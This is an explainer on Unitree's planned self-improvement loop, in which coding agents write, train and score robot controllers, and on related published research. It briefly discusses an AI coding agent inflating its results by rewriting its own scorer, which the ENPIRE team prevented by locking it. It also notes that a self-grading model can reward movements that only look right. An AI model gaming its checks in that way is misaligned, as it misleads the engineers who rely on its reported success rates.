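# Unitree's self-evolving humanoid robots and Wang Xingxing's 2027 forecast for embodied AI

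## What did Unitree announce, and who is making the claim?

Unitree Robotics, based in Hangzhou, China, makes four-legged and humanoid robots. On 22 October 2026 its founder, Wang Xingxing, told a conference in the city that Unitree wants AI models to take over much of the work of programming its robots. The news agency report *宇树科技正预研物理AI自进化大模型* (徐 and 刘, 2026) quotes his outline of the method. A model searches for research papers, writes code, trains the result in simulation and tests it in the real world, then scores the tests itself and feeds the scores back. Unitree calls this "self-evolution", but "self-improvement loop" is a plainer name, since the robot's software, not its hardware, would improve from round to round.

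CCTV, China's state broadcaster, also asked Wang that day when physical AI would have its "ChatGPT moment", when a technology moves from demonstrations to wide use. According to 央视财经's *王兴兴接受央视采访* (2026), he said it could come next year if things go quickly, perhaps the year after if they go slowly, and in about five years at the latest. Wang uses "physical AI" interchangeably with "embodied AI", which is AI that perceives and acts through a body such as a robot. He claimed less about the loop in the interview than in the speech. He said Unitree was still setting it up step by step, that AI models "take part" in writing the code, and that either a model or a person judges the tests.

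企业家杂志's *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026) reported that Unitree itself held the event, the "2026 World Physical AI Conference and Unitree Partner Ecosystem Conference", as the first partner conference in its ten-year history. The audience therefore consisted largely of firms with a business interest in Unitree's success. Wang's speech was titled "Believe, believe in AI as much as possible", and he argued partly by analogy with language models. 第一财经's *宇树科技王兴兴：AI模型的输入输出和真实机器人的对齐是具身智能迈过ChatGPT时刻最核心挑战* (2026) summarized him as saying that the leading language-model companies had, in a sense, already achieved self-evolution internally, with models writing programs and collecting data while people only guide them. Unitree plans to apply the same idea to robots. The press accounts of this self-evolution loop rest on what Wang said at the conference.

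### A plan from August

Some of the October coverage treated the loop as new. *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие* (2026), the Russian newspaper Российская газета's summary of a South China Morning Post story, reported that Wang had presented the project to the public that day and called it the company's most important initiative of the year. TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* had a headline about "the next big leap for humanoids".

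The plan was already two months old. Wang first proposed it on 19 August 2026, at a lunch to thank guests after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai that day. This account comes from 雷峰网's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲*, an edited transcript with an introduction, published on a Chinese technology site. On 20 August Wang explained the loop at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and said Unitree had proposed it only the day before. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) described the plan in English within hours of the speech.

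In August Wang described the project as 预研, roughly "preliminary research", which is one of the few clues to how far the work has got. The agency report from Hangzhou used the same word two months later and gave no result from a completed round of the loop.

The 2027 date had also come up before Hangzhou. On 12 October, at the opening of an industry fair in Shanghai, Wang said that the turning point could come within a year or two. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reported that he credited the recent release of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 and said its successor GPT-7, due the following year, might remove the remaining obstacles. The next day, TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'* had 2027 in its headline. The loop and the date first appeared together in Hangzhou.

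### Wang Xingxing and his company

Wang comes from Ningbo, on China's east coast. *The Robots Cometh*, a Time magazine profile (Campbell, 2026), traces his interest in robots to age ten, when he saw televised experiments by Marc Raibert, the founder of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics. He studied mechatronics in Hangzhou and then took a master's course at Shanghai University, where he built a four-legged robot called XDog.

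According to 极客公园's *宇树上市开盘暴涨6倍，王兴兴的10年长跑进入下半场* (2026), Wang built the robot XDog entirely by himself, from the circuit boards that drive the motors to the control algorithms, on a budget of 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. He put off his graduation because the robot was only half finished. In August 2015 it won second prize in a Shanghai design competition, and the 80,000 yuan prize later became his starting capital. He looked for investors around that time and found none. In 2016 he took a job at the drone maker DJI but left within three months, because a video of XDog had spread abroad and people were writing to ask whether they could buy one. He founded Unitree in August 2016, at 26.

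The company sold robot dogs in its first years and moved into humanoids by 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*. Its first humanoid was the H1. The G1 followed in May 2024, and Unitree had produced more than 10,000 G1s by October 2026. Later models include the H2 and the H2-X, which Unitree launched on the eve of the Hangzhou conference. According to Campbell, Unitree delivered more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, over a quarter of the world market and more than any other maker. Fortune (2026) dates the company's fame to the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's new year show, in which Unitree humanoids danced alongside people. Unitree's August listing made it the first humanoid robot maker on China's domestic stock market, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported.

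Wang is now chairman, general manager and chief technology officer. Few people are better placed to know what Unitree's engineers can do, or have more to gain if investors and partners believe that the breakthrough is close. But in his August speech, the day after Unitree's shares began trading, he said that the company had held back from large-scale deployment because its robots were still less efficient than people and needed new training for each new task. He would probably have left that out if he only wanted to talk up the shares.

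Unitree has shown that it can build agile robots in quantity. But the loop concerns the software that decides what a robot should do with its body, which 极客公园 called the harder question and one the company must answer in its "second half".

### How a robot learns to move

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors. Many times a second, a walking robot's controller reads the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body, and sends a target position to each motor. Engineers used to write the controller's rules by hand. In many current robots, the controller is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. Training means changing those numbers until the robot moves as intended.

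One way to train a robot is by imitation. A person steers the robot's arms through folding a towel several hundred times, and the training program adjusts the network until it produces much the same movement from the same camera view. These recordings are called real-robot data. They are slow to collect because every hour of data takes at least an hour of a robot's time and usually an hour of a person's.

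The other common way is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a numerical reward. Suppose a walking robot gets 1 point for every second it keeps to the speed it was told to walk at, and loses 10 points if it falls. A controller that lunges forward and falls after 4 seconds scores 4 − 10 = −6. One that shuffles along at the right speed for 20 seconds scores 20. The training program repeatedly tries many small variations and shifts the network towards those that score higher. It looks for the controller that maximises the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the length of the attempt. (In practice, later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones.) Only the scoring rule is specific to walking, and writing one that produces the desired movement takes skill and many attempts. This is part of the work that Unitree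 hopes to hand to AI.

A million falls would wreck a physical robot, so most of this trial and error happens in simulation, where a program calculates how the robot, the floor and nearby objects would move. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, faster than real time.

A controller trained in simulation can fail on a real robot. For example, the simulated floor might hold a sideways push of up to 0.8 times the robot's weight, and the controller might settle on a stride that needs 0.6. The foot grips in simulation, but on a polished floor that can hold only 0.4, it slides and the robot falls. This loss of performance between the simulated and the physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap. Engineers narrow it by randomly varying friction, weight and motor delay during training so that the controller has to cope with a range of conditions, but this helps only with the differences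 they thought of. The hardware test in Wang's loop matters because it is the only step that can reveal an error in the simulator itself.

Two further types of model are used for tasks such as clearing a table, which require much more understanding of the scene than walking does. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Given a picture of a cluttered table and the words "put the cup on the tray", it produces the sequence of arm and hand motions. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often as a result of an action. Given a picture of a cup near the edge of the table and a planned push of five centimetres, it should predict that the cup will end up on the floor. 财联社's *物理AI进入爆发前夜？* (2026) quotes analysts at the brokerage Guojin Securities, who say that the VLA turns what the robot sees and hears into actions, while the world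 model supplies predictions for choosing among those actions. In August, Wang named VLAs and world models as the two main schools of work on embodied AI.

A coding agent is a different kind of AI model from these. It is a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs over many steps with little human help. If asked to get a simulated robot up a ten-centimetre step, it might write a scoring rule, start the training, read the error message when the program crashes, fix the fault and start again. It can do the work of the engineer who trains the controller, without having to move the robot's limbs itself. In Beijing, Wang showed a simple example of the loop that included a coding agent. He told the audience that such agents already did fairly well at programming simple reinforcement learning algorithms, and that anyone interested could try it.

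### Where the phrase "ChatGPT moment" comes from

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months generative AI had gone from a specialist subject to a mass product. In its October report, China Daily traces the expression "ChatGPT moment" to "iPhone moment", a phrase that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, used in 2023 to compare ChatGPT's arrival with that of Apple's phone. People in other fields then began to ask when their own ChatGPT moment would come. Wang was among them by August 2025, when The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025) quoted him as saying that robotics was one to three years away from that point.

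The comparison with ChatGPT blurs the difference between a technology working and being widely used. That difference mattered little for ChatGPT, which became useful and spread across the world at almost the same time because new users needed only a web browser. Robots, however, have to be manufactured, and Wang told CCTV that the industry will need to make on the order of ten million a year for them to enter factories, shops and homes widely. In Hangzhou he also said that a technical breakthrough takes five to ten years to reach everyone. His test for a ChatGPT moment in robotics is that a robot should manage about 80% of the tasks it is given in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. This measures ability, not sales, so a robot could pass the test in 2027 and still be rare in 2030.

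### Events from July to October 2026

- 23 July: Time publishes its profile, in which Wang places the ChatGPT moment two to ten years away. On the same day TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026) reports a speech in Xi'an in which he gave two to three years as the fastest case.
- 10 August: Unitree opens subscriptions for its shares, as China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports.
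- Mid-August: Unitree previews a humanoid called Superman. TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) gives the company's figures for it.
- 19 August: Unitree's shares begin trading in Shanghai. At the lunch afterwards Wang proposes the self-improvement loop for the first time.
- 20 August: Wang explains the loop at the World Robot Conference in Beijing.
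- 12 October: In Shanghai, Wang shortens his forecast to a year or two and cites GPT-6.
- 21 October: Unitree launches the H2-X, a humanoid 170 centimetres tall that weighs 65 kilograms.
- 22 October: Wang presents the loop again at Unitree's conference in Hangzhou, and tells CCTV that the ChatGPT moment could come in 2027.

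## How is the self-improvement loop supposed to work?

Wang gave his fullest account of the loop in Beijing on 20 August. 雷峰网 published a long edited transcript of that speech, as did the trade magazine 电子产品世界 in *从展品走向产品，王兴兴预判人形机器人的下一个十年* (2026). The two transcripts agree on the order of the steps. Wang was briefer in Hangzhou two months later, and the accounts differ mainly over who scores the tests.

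### From papers to a scored test

Unitree's staff start the process by giving a leading AI model rules, experience, constraints and tools. Wang did not say what each of these includes, but ordinary robotics practice suggests some examples. A rule might require every new controller to pass in simulation before it runs on hardware. "Experience" could mean an engineer's notes on past failures. A constraint might limit a gripper's force, and the tools would include the simulator, the company's existing code and time on a robot.

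The model then searches the internet for recent papers and open-source projects, and writes control code for the robot. In the simple example Wang showed, a coding agent writes a reinforcement learning program, which then trains the controller. But he also said the code could call other large models and control the physical robot through them. In that case the agent would write something closer to a script, such as one that uses a vision model to locate a cup, sends the instruction "pick up the cup" to a VLA, then checks the camera image to see whether it worked. Such a script can fail because its steps are in the wrong order, even if every model it calls works well, and fixing it may require no training.

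The code runs in simulation first, and whatever passes is tested on a physical robot. AI models score part of the results and people score the rest. Wang said people are kept involved because they can very easily tell whether a result is good or bad. The scores go back to the coding agent, which writes the next version. Wang warned that real use would be more complicated than his example.

China Daily also reported in August that both AI systems and human engineers would evaluate the tests. Wang's Hangzhou speech, as Xu and Liu of Xinhua quoted it, didn't mention human scorers, though he mentioned them to CCTV Finance the same day. He probably left them out for brevity, since the quotation describes the whole loop in one sentence. Human scoring matters because a model that grades its own work can reward movements that only look right.

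### An invented example: the dropped cup

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. None of its numbers come from Unitree.

Suppose a robot has to lift a plastic cup of water from a table and set it upright on a tray. The engineers choose this goal, limit the grip to 8 newtons so the cup doesn't buckle, and allow each version of the controller 20 attempts on a real robot. The full cup weighs about 2 newtons (200 grams). Two fingers hold it by friction, so each must press with a force of at least W / (2μ), where W is the weight of the cup and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and plastic.

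The starting controller is trained in a simulator where the friction coefficient μ is always 0.5, so each finger must press with at least 2 newtons to hold the cup. The reward is 10 points for a cup upright on the tray, minus 5 for a drop and half a point for every newton of grip. A successful attempt earns 8.75 points with a grip of 2.5 newtons and 7.25 with a grip of 5.5, so the training settles on the lighter grip. This works nearly every time in simulation, but on the real robot the cup slips out of the fingers in 12 of 20 attempts. The water is cold, some of the cups are damp, and μ falls as low as 0.2, which raises the force needed from each finger to 5 newtons.

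In round one, the coding agent receives the scores and a note from the engineer who watched, reporting that the cup is wet and slides during the lift. The agent finds a paper on varying friction during training and makes two changes. The simulator now picks a friction coefficient μ between 0.2 and 0.6 for each attempt, and the reward no longer penalises grips below 6 newtons. After retraining, the controller presses with about 5.5 newtons. On the real robot, 15 of 20 cups end up upright on the tray.

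**Round two** addresses the five remaining failures, in which the robot opens its fingers two centimetres above the tray and the cup tips over. The simulated camera measured distance perfectly, unlike the real one, so more practice in the old simulator would never have exposed the fault. The agent adds random errors to the simulated camera. It also rewrites the control code so that the hand keeps lowering the cup until a wrist sensor detects that the tray is supporting it, and only then lets go. The AI scorer now counts 18 of 20 cups upright, but the engineer fails two of those 18 because half the water has spilled onto the table.

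| Invented example | Starting version | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Penalty for all grip force | Penalty only above 6 newtons | Same as round one |
| Simulated training data | Fixed friction, perfect camera | Varied friction, perfect camera | Varied friction, camera errors |
| Control code | Opens fingers at the estimated height | Same as the start | Opens fingers once the tray carries the cup |
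| Earlier real attempts to learn from | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Cups upright on the tray | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The 8-newton limit, the hand, the motors and the coding agent stay the same throughout. The agent has more notes to read in round two, but it is the same language model with the same internal numbers. The goal also stays fixed until the engineer sees the wet table. It didn't include anything about spilling, and whether spilling matters depends on what the robot is for, which the agent cannot look up in a paper.

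The table makes progress look steadier than it is. The rise from 8 to 15 successes is probably real, but the rise from 15 to 18 could easily be luck. Distinguishing a true success rate of 75% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence takes about 100 attempts with each version, and someone has to refill the cup and put it back every time.

### What people still do

Wang wants people to do less of the work. According to Российская газета, he said in Hangzhou that every robotics engineer used to write and debug code by hand, and that he expects better AI models to take over most of the planning and debugging. People would still set the constraints and do part of the scoring. They would also choose the goals, since the AI in Wang's outline looks for methods and does not pick the tasks.

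Simate, a young company building a similar system, has specified in more detail how people and AI divide the work. According to 模速空间's *模速WOW时刻* (2026), a promotional article from the Shanghai incubator that houses Simate, researchers set the goals, hypotheses and physical safety limits, while agents change the code, launch experiments and run evaluations. The agents run low-risk, easily checked experiments on their own. When an experiment is risky or calls for expert judgement, the system returns the decision to a researcher.

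Wang's outline, as reported in the press, includes constraints but no rule for when the agent must stop and ask. Such a rule would be worth knowing because a bad line of code in a robot's controller can swing a metal arm at the person scoring the test. Unitree's newest humanoid, the H2-X, dents a car door with one kick in its launch film, according to 央视财经.

### Do the robots improve themselves?

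The phrase "robots improve themselves" could describe at least three different things, and press coverage of Unitree's plan tends to run them together.

One is AI-run engineering, in which a company's coding agents do work that its engineers used to do, and the robots improve when the company installs the new software. This is what Unitree describes, and the dropped cup is an example of it. The robot supplies test results but has no part in designing its next controller.

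Another is learning on the job. A household robot that dropped a cup at breakfast would adjust its own grip and do better at lunch, without waiting for an update from the manufacturer. Some people in the industry have something closer to this in mind. Mu Yao of SeeAct AI, for example, argued in the 雷峰网 interview *SeeAct AI穆尧：具身智能终局，一定是从“被训练”走向“自我进化”｜物理AI50人* that what robots really lack is experience, not data. Unitree's plan includes feedback from robots in use, but that feedback would pass through the company's development loop, and Wang did not describe robots retraining themselves in customers' homes.

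In its most ambitious sense, self-improvement means a model that rewrites itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may change its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. As 新智元's *英伟达年度“最危险”论文* (2026) explains, the proofs would take so much computing power that the idea has been nearly impossible to put into practice. The same article covers a June 2026 paper from the University of Cambridge, Nvidia and others on a "Red Queen Gödel Machine", in which an AI writes new learning algorithms, tests them in a closed environment, keeps the ones that succeed, and builds stricter evaluators for its later versions.

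In a self-rewriting system, each improvement can help produce the next. For example, if a language model helps build a better one, the new model may also be a better researcher. Unitree's loop lacks this feature. Improving a cup-grasping controller gives the coding agent more test results to work from, but it doesn't make the agent a better programmer. The agent's own ability grows only when somebody trains or releases a better model.

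This weakens Wang's analogy with language-model companies. It also bears on his final aim, which Российская газета reports is an automated cycle that could speed up the development of robot algorithms exponentially. Exponential growth requires each gain to enlarge the next, and nothing in the published outline does this reliably.

The project's name adds to the confusion. 徐 and 刘 call it a large model, "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1.0", but they describe a whole system with an AI model, a simulator, physical robots and a scoring method. Unitree might later train its own model on the loop's output. That would bring the project somewhat closer to the strongest meaning, but Wang has not said that the coding agent would alter itself.

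### Wang's reasons for building it

Wang's best argument is that he expects the loop to improve month by month, as general AI models do. If next year's language model writes better training programs, Unitree can use it to get better controllers from the same simulator and robots. However, rivals can use much the same models, so this would speed up the whole industry without putting Unitree ahead.

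Developers also have a lot of work to do on the system around a strong general model. 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 on RoboDojo-Agent, a robotics benchmark, while a system from the specialist company Manifold AI scored 46.58. The size of that gap shows that performance depends on more than the general model.

He also argued that the loop could use more varied data, because people are very slow at handling it. *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来* (高, 2026) lists simulation, real-world recordings and data from people. This argument is plausible but incomplete. A coding agent can sort recordings, convert file formats and throw out failed attempts faster than a person, but it cannot recover information that nobody recorded. A video of someone lifting a cup shows where the hand goes but not how hard the fingers press, and grip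 force was the whole problem in round one of the example. Repeated tests also don't create variety on their own. After two rounds, the example's robot has 40 more recordings, all of plastic cups on the same table.

The argument about feedback from deployed robots is weaker, at least for now. Wang said that as more robots go into use, they will produce more test data and more measures of success. But Unitree is holding back large-scale deployment until its robots are better, and the loop is supposed to be what improves them. Unitree can begin in its own laboratories and factories, where it already runs simple tests, but the early rounds won't have the large fleet of working robots that the argument assumes.

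The feedback is also slow. 模速空间 points out that after one failed grasp, a team may have to collect new data and then spend days retraining and redeploying. A software company that finds a bug can often change a line of code and rerun its tests within minutes.

Wang's remaining reason, which 电子产品世界 gives most fully, is that skills would accumulate over days and months, so that Unitree no longer develops a skill one day and wastes it the next. Keeping the code, scores and notes from every round would help with this, though any well-run engineering team already does it. But training a neural network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, so the company has to retest each skill to be sure the robot still has it. With 50 skills and 20 attempts at each on a real robot, one full check takes 1,000 attempts, or more than 33 hours of robot time at two minutes per attempt. Simulation can cover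 much of this testing, but only as far as the simulator matches the robot.

There is some evidence that several skills can share one model. Wang said a single Unitree model can switch between seven or eight tasks while tidying a meeting room. But Unitree collected the data and trained the model in that same room, and 企业家杂志 notes that a skill that works in the laboratory may need adjusting again in a new environment. If every skill had to be retuned for each customer, a library of skills would still save Unitree some work, but much less than Wang's argument suggests.

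### How far the project has got

On 22 October the project was still in "pre-research", as it had been in August. It had a version number by then, but Unitree was still setting up the loop. This is consistent with Unitree having some of the parts working but not yet joined into a routine process. Wang did not say how many full rounds, if any, Unitree has completed on a physical robot without an engineer stepping in to repair something.

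China Daily, Xinhua and 央视财经 mention no paper, released code or measurements from the loop in their reports on Wang's announcements. The closest thing to a result is Wang's August remark about coding agents and simple reinforcement learning, but he was describing what such agents can do in general and gave no success rate. 企业家杂志 wrote on 25 October that Unitree had mainly disclosed the technical idea, and that the system's training efficiency, ability to transfer skills and success rate in real settings remained unproven.

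智东西's *让AI研发下一代机器人！成立三个月登顶物理AI评测榜单，押注Physical RSI* (2026) reported in September that a model developed with the help of Simate's automated research system had reached first place on the RoboDojo benchmark, three months after the company was founded. The ranking gives outsiders a number to compare, but it doesn't show how much of the work the AI did and how much the researchers did.

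## Have similar loops worked in published research?

Unitree has released no results from its loop, but other laboratories have built similar ones since 2023 and published the results. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, covers 302 systems. It ranks those in which an AI model writes the robot's control code by how much they improve on their own. The simplest only write code, better ones repair it after a failure, and some keep what worked for later tasks. Such loops now generally work for robot arms doing short tabletop tasks, but there is much less evidence that they work for humanoids.

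### Eureka and DrEureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is an early system that automates the writing of rewards for reinforcement learning. It gave the language model GPT-4 a description of each task and the relevant parts of the simulator's source code. GPT-4 proposed 16 reward functions, and the system trained a simulated robot with each one. For the best of the 16, it then showed GPT-4 how each part of the reward had changed during training, along with the robot's score on the task. GPT-4 used these statistics to write 16 revised versions, and the process repeated for five rounds in total. The statistics are useful because GPT-4 can't tell from a final score alone which part to fix. For example, if a bonus for keeping the fingers near a cube never changes during training, the robot is learning nothing from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or remove it.

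Eureka searches for a reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the controller that the training algorithm A produces from R, and F scores that controller on the task. GPT-4 wrote R, but F came with the benchmark. On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average gain of 52% on a normalised score. Eureka tried 400 candidate rewards per task, over five runs of five rounds each, which is far more than an expert would have the patience to try.

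*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to physical robots, including Unitree's Go1 robot dog. This time GPT-4 also had instructions to write rewards that kept the robot safe. The system then changed friction, weight and other properties of the simulator one at a time to find the range in which the trained controller still worked, and GPT-4 chose how much to vary each property within that range. On a five-metre track, with a target speed of 2 metres per second, the Go1 averaged 1.66 metres per second across 16 settings chosen this way and 1.83 with the best of them. It reached 1.32 with a set-up designed by people, and didn't walk at all with a plain Eureka reward and no variation in the simulator.

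DrEureka also got a Go1 to balance on a yoga ball for about 15 seconds at a time in the laboratory, a task that had no ready-made training set-up. But it covers only half of what Unitree is planning, because all the revising happened in simulation. The researchers tested all 16 settings on the real robot and reported the best and average results, but they fed nothing from those tests back to GPT-4.

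### Legged robots since DrEureka

In most later work on legged robots, the revising also happens in simulation. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent ran training experiments for a four-legged robot on four graphics processors, and part of its job was to get the simulator running. In *HARBOR* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues had several agents handle the whole process, from setting up the simulator to designing rewards and tuning the training algorithm. They covered 16 tasks, some involving walking, and report that the resulting controllers can also run on real robots.

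Researchers disagree about whether a language model should write rewards. According to *MimicAgent* (2026), generated rewards are brittle and often don't follow the instruction, especially on unusual machines such as four-legged robots with wheels. Its coding agents instead write a rough example of the movement, which the controller learns to copy. This suits movements like a jump, where it is easier to sketch the path of the body than to define a good jump in numbers. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) keeps the rewards, but the language model only proposes rules for a gait, and recordings of expert movement supply the numbers. So far its results come only from simulation.

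It also helps if the AI can see the robot move. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), another survey, compares two reward-writing systems on simulated humanoid tasks, with GPT-4.1 judging how well the movement matched the instruction. A system that read only training statistics, as Eureka does, scored 0.47, while one that also looked at the trained movement scored 0.70. A humanoid can score well on forward speed while dragging one leg, and the statistics may not show the problem.

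*HuGo* (2026) is the closest published match to Unitree's plan on a humanoid. A language model writes the program that decides what the robot does next, while a separate, already trained controller moves the body and keeps its balance. After each attempt, the model reads the logs and selected video frames and makes small edits to the program. Programs developed in simulation worked unchanged on a physical humanoid for pushing a button and lifting a box. Revising them the same way after real attempts could improve the results further, so a coding model can use feedback from a real humanoid. But *HuGo* doesn't change the controller, which Unitree would need to retrain for a new way of walking.

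### Coding agents with their own robot arms

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley ran the full loop on real robots. They set up eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and a coding agent. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position, inserting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, seating a graphics card in its socket and cutting a zip tie.

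People do most of their work at the start. For each task, they record a few minutes of successes and failures, and a coding agent writes a scoring program that tells the two apart. The scorer for fastening a zip tie, for instance, checks from two camera angles whether the strap passes through the head. The agent also writes a program that resets the scene after each attempt, and people judge whether both programs work. The team then locks them so that an agent can't raise its success rate by rewriting the scorer.

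After that, the agents work alone. They read papers, change the training code, run the robot, study the logs and video, and try again. They also share code, so a good idea at one station can spread to the others. For pin insertion, they tried dozens of ideas, and a few produced most of the improvement. One change, which kept the controller's movements close to recorded examples, added 10.8 percentage points.

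The agents reached 99% success at pushing the block, inserting pins and cutting the zip tie. For the pins, they reached the required 50 successes in a row faster than an earlier human-in-the-loop method. One station needed more than an hour and a half, while eight working together needed about 40 minutes.

The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it allows the robot eight tries at each task. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. They are not independent, because the robot can see what went wrong and correct it, and recovering from a slip is a valuable skill. But a factory manager who read "99%" would probably expect the robot to succeed on the first try. The resets also tend to start the robot at the hardest step, with the pin already above the hole, so the test leaves out much of the surrounding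 job.

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents, based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed at it on the physical robot.

### Learning or just trying again?

A success rate can rise because an agent has learned something or because it has had more attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, tried to separate the two, using seven language models on 330 simulated and five physical tasks. They compared one long session with the best of three short ones that took the same total time. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had its first success after a median of 21 minutes, and three 40-minute sessions did slightly better than a single two-hour one. Three other models needed about an hour or more to get anything working. For those models, the long session did better by 5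 to 24 percentage points, so continuing in one session helped when the task was hard enough.

The agents could also keep a library of code and notes from one task to the next, which is the accumulation of skills that Wang Xingxing is counting on. The library helped most when a model succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time without it, adding 12 points on average. Above 80%, it added less than one point. A bad library can lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% on the hardest tasks with no library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with one that Claude Opus 5 had written. Unitree may get better results by saving less of what the loop produces and checking it than by saving everything.

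The physical tests used a pair of robot arms. Each agent practised a task for up to 12 hours and had to learn to reset the scene itself. On most tasks, practice ended early if the robot succeeded ten times in a row. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on ten scenes that a person had set up. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 70% across the five tasks, GPT-6 Astra 41% and Opus 5 36%. (GPT-6 Astra reached 88% when it steered the arms live instead of writing a program in advance.)

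These scores are lower than the practice results would suggest. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of those six programs then succeeded on all ten test scenes, and two succeeded on only four. Luck may explain part of the gap. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has about an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten of any given ten attempts, and hours of practice give it many chances at such a streak.

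Wang, Li and colleagues' explanation is that the agents' resets made practice too easy. The block needed to turn by more than 90 degrees in only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts at block pushing, but in 6 of the 10 test scenes. The agents also turned single mishaps into permanent rules. One of Fable 5.1's rules limited the arm's reach to 49 centimetres, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended it to 56, and Fable 5.1 failed on two scenes beyond that limit. An engineer at Unitree could catch both problems by choosing the test scenes independently and asking the agent to recheck its old rules.

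### A loop that ran 123 rounds and failed

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang Jiaming, 2026) describes a loop that ran for several weeks and never completed its main task, although over 123 rounds it produced many changes that passed their tests. Coding agents wrote programs for a simulated kitchen robot, studied its failures, and could install other AI models when something was missing. The task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. People could repair the testing system but not the robot's skills.

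The agents did solve one difficult problem, which was finding bottles that were out of view at the start. At first they kept trying to improve how the robot chose among the objects it could see. After the evaluator was corrected, its reports showed that the target was not visible. The agents then requested a model for choosing camera positions, found a bug in the planner they received, and built a routine for looking around.

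The agents never got the robot to identify the top shelf reliably. Its image model could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. The agents tried to compensate with geometric rules, until one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code, but the robot still typically chose the shelf below. According to Wang Jiaming, the robot needed a model that understands both images and language. The agents installed such models late in the run, but the robot's programs never called them.

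The length of the task made it harder to complete and to learn from. If p_j is the chance of completing step j once all the earlier steps have worked, the chance of completing m steps is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m. With 15 steps at 90% each, that is about 21%. If the first step works only one time in ten, nine attempts out of ten produce no data on the other 14. Almost all the accepted changes were therefore to perception, the first step, and the later skills got little practice.

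People had to repair the testing system about twice for every accepted skill change from the agents. This was one long experiment without a control group, and a better choice of image model at the start might have changed the outcome. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, so weak coding is not an obvious explanation. Most household jobs have many steps and instructions like "the top shelf", so other loops will probably have the same trouble.

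### How a robot learns from its own attempts

A robot can also improve from its own attempts in the real world without a coding agent. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used this approach at the company Physical Intelligence to improve a VLA that controls a two-armed robot. The robot folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes. It first learns each task from demonstrations, then attempts it many times while people label each attempt a success or a failure. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.

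The labels become rewards by a simple rule. Every time step costs 1 point until the robot finishes, and a failure costs a large extra penalty. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many points the robot will still lose. On a successful attempt this is just the number of steps left. The system can then work out the "advantage" A of a series of actions, which measures whether they went better than expected:

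A = (rewards over the next N steps) + (predicted value after those steps) − (predicted value now)

Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, so the predicted value is −100. Fifty steps later, the shirt is nearly folded and the network predicts 30 more. Then A = −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the network predicted 90 more steps, A would be −50 − 90 + 100 = −40.

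Actions above a set threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The operator's corrections always get the positive label. The VLA then trains on all the actions with the label as part of its input, so even clumsy attempts help teach it what a negative example looks like. When the robot next runs, its instructions include the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement it has learned to associate with that label.

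In folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and hourly output rose by about 50% over the two rounds. In box assembly, they made 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Hourly output fell after the first round but reached about twice the starting level after the second.

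Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations alone, the final version more than doubled hourly output on espresso and varied laundry, and had about half as many failures. Somebody might pay for these jobs, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. But people still labelled the attempts, corrected mistakes and reset the scene.

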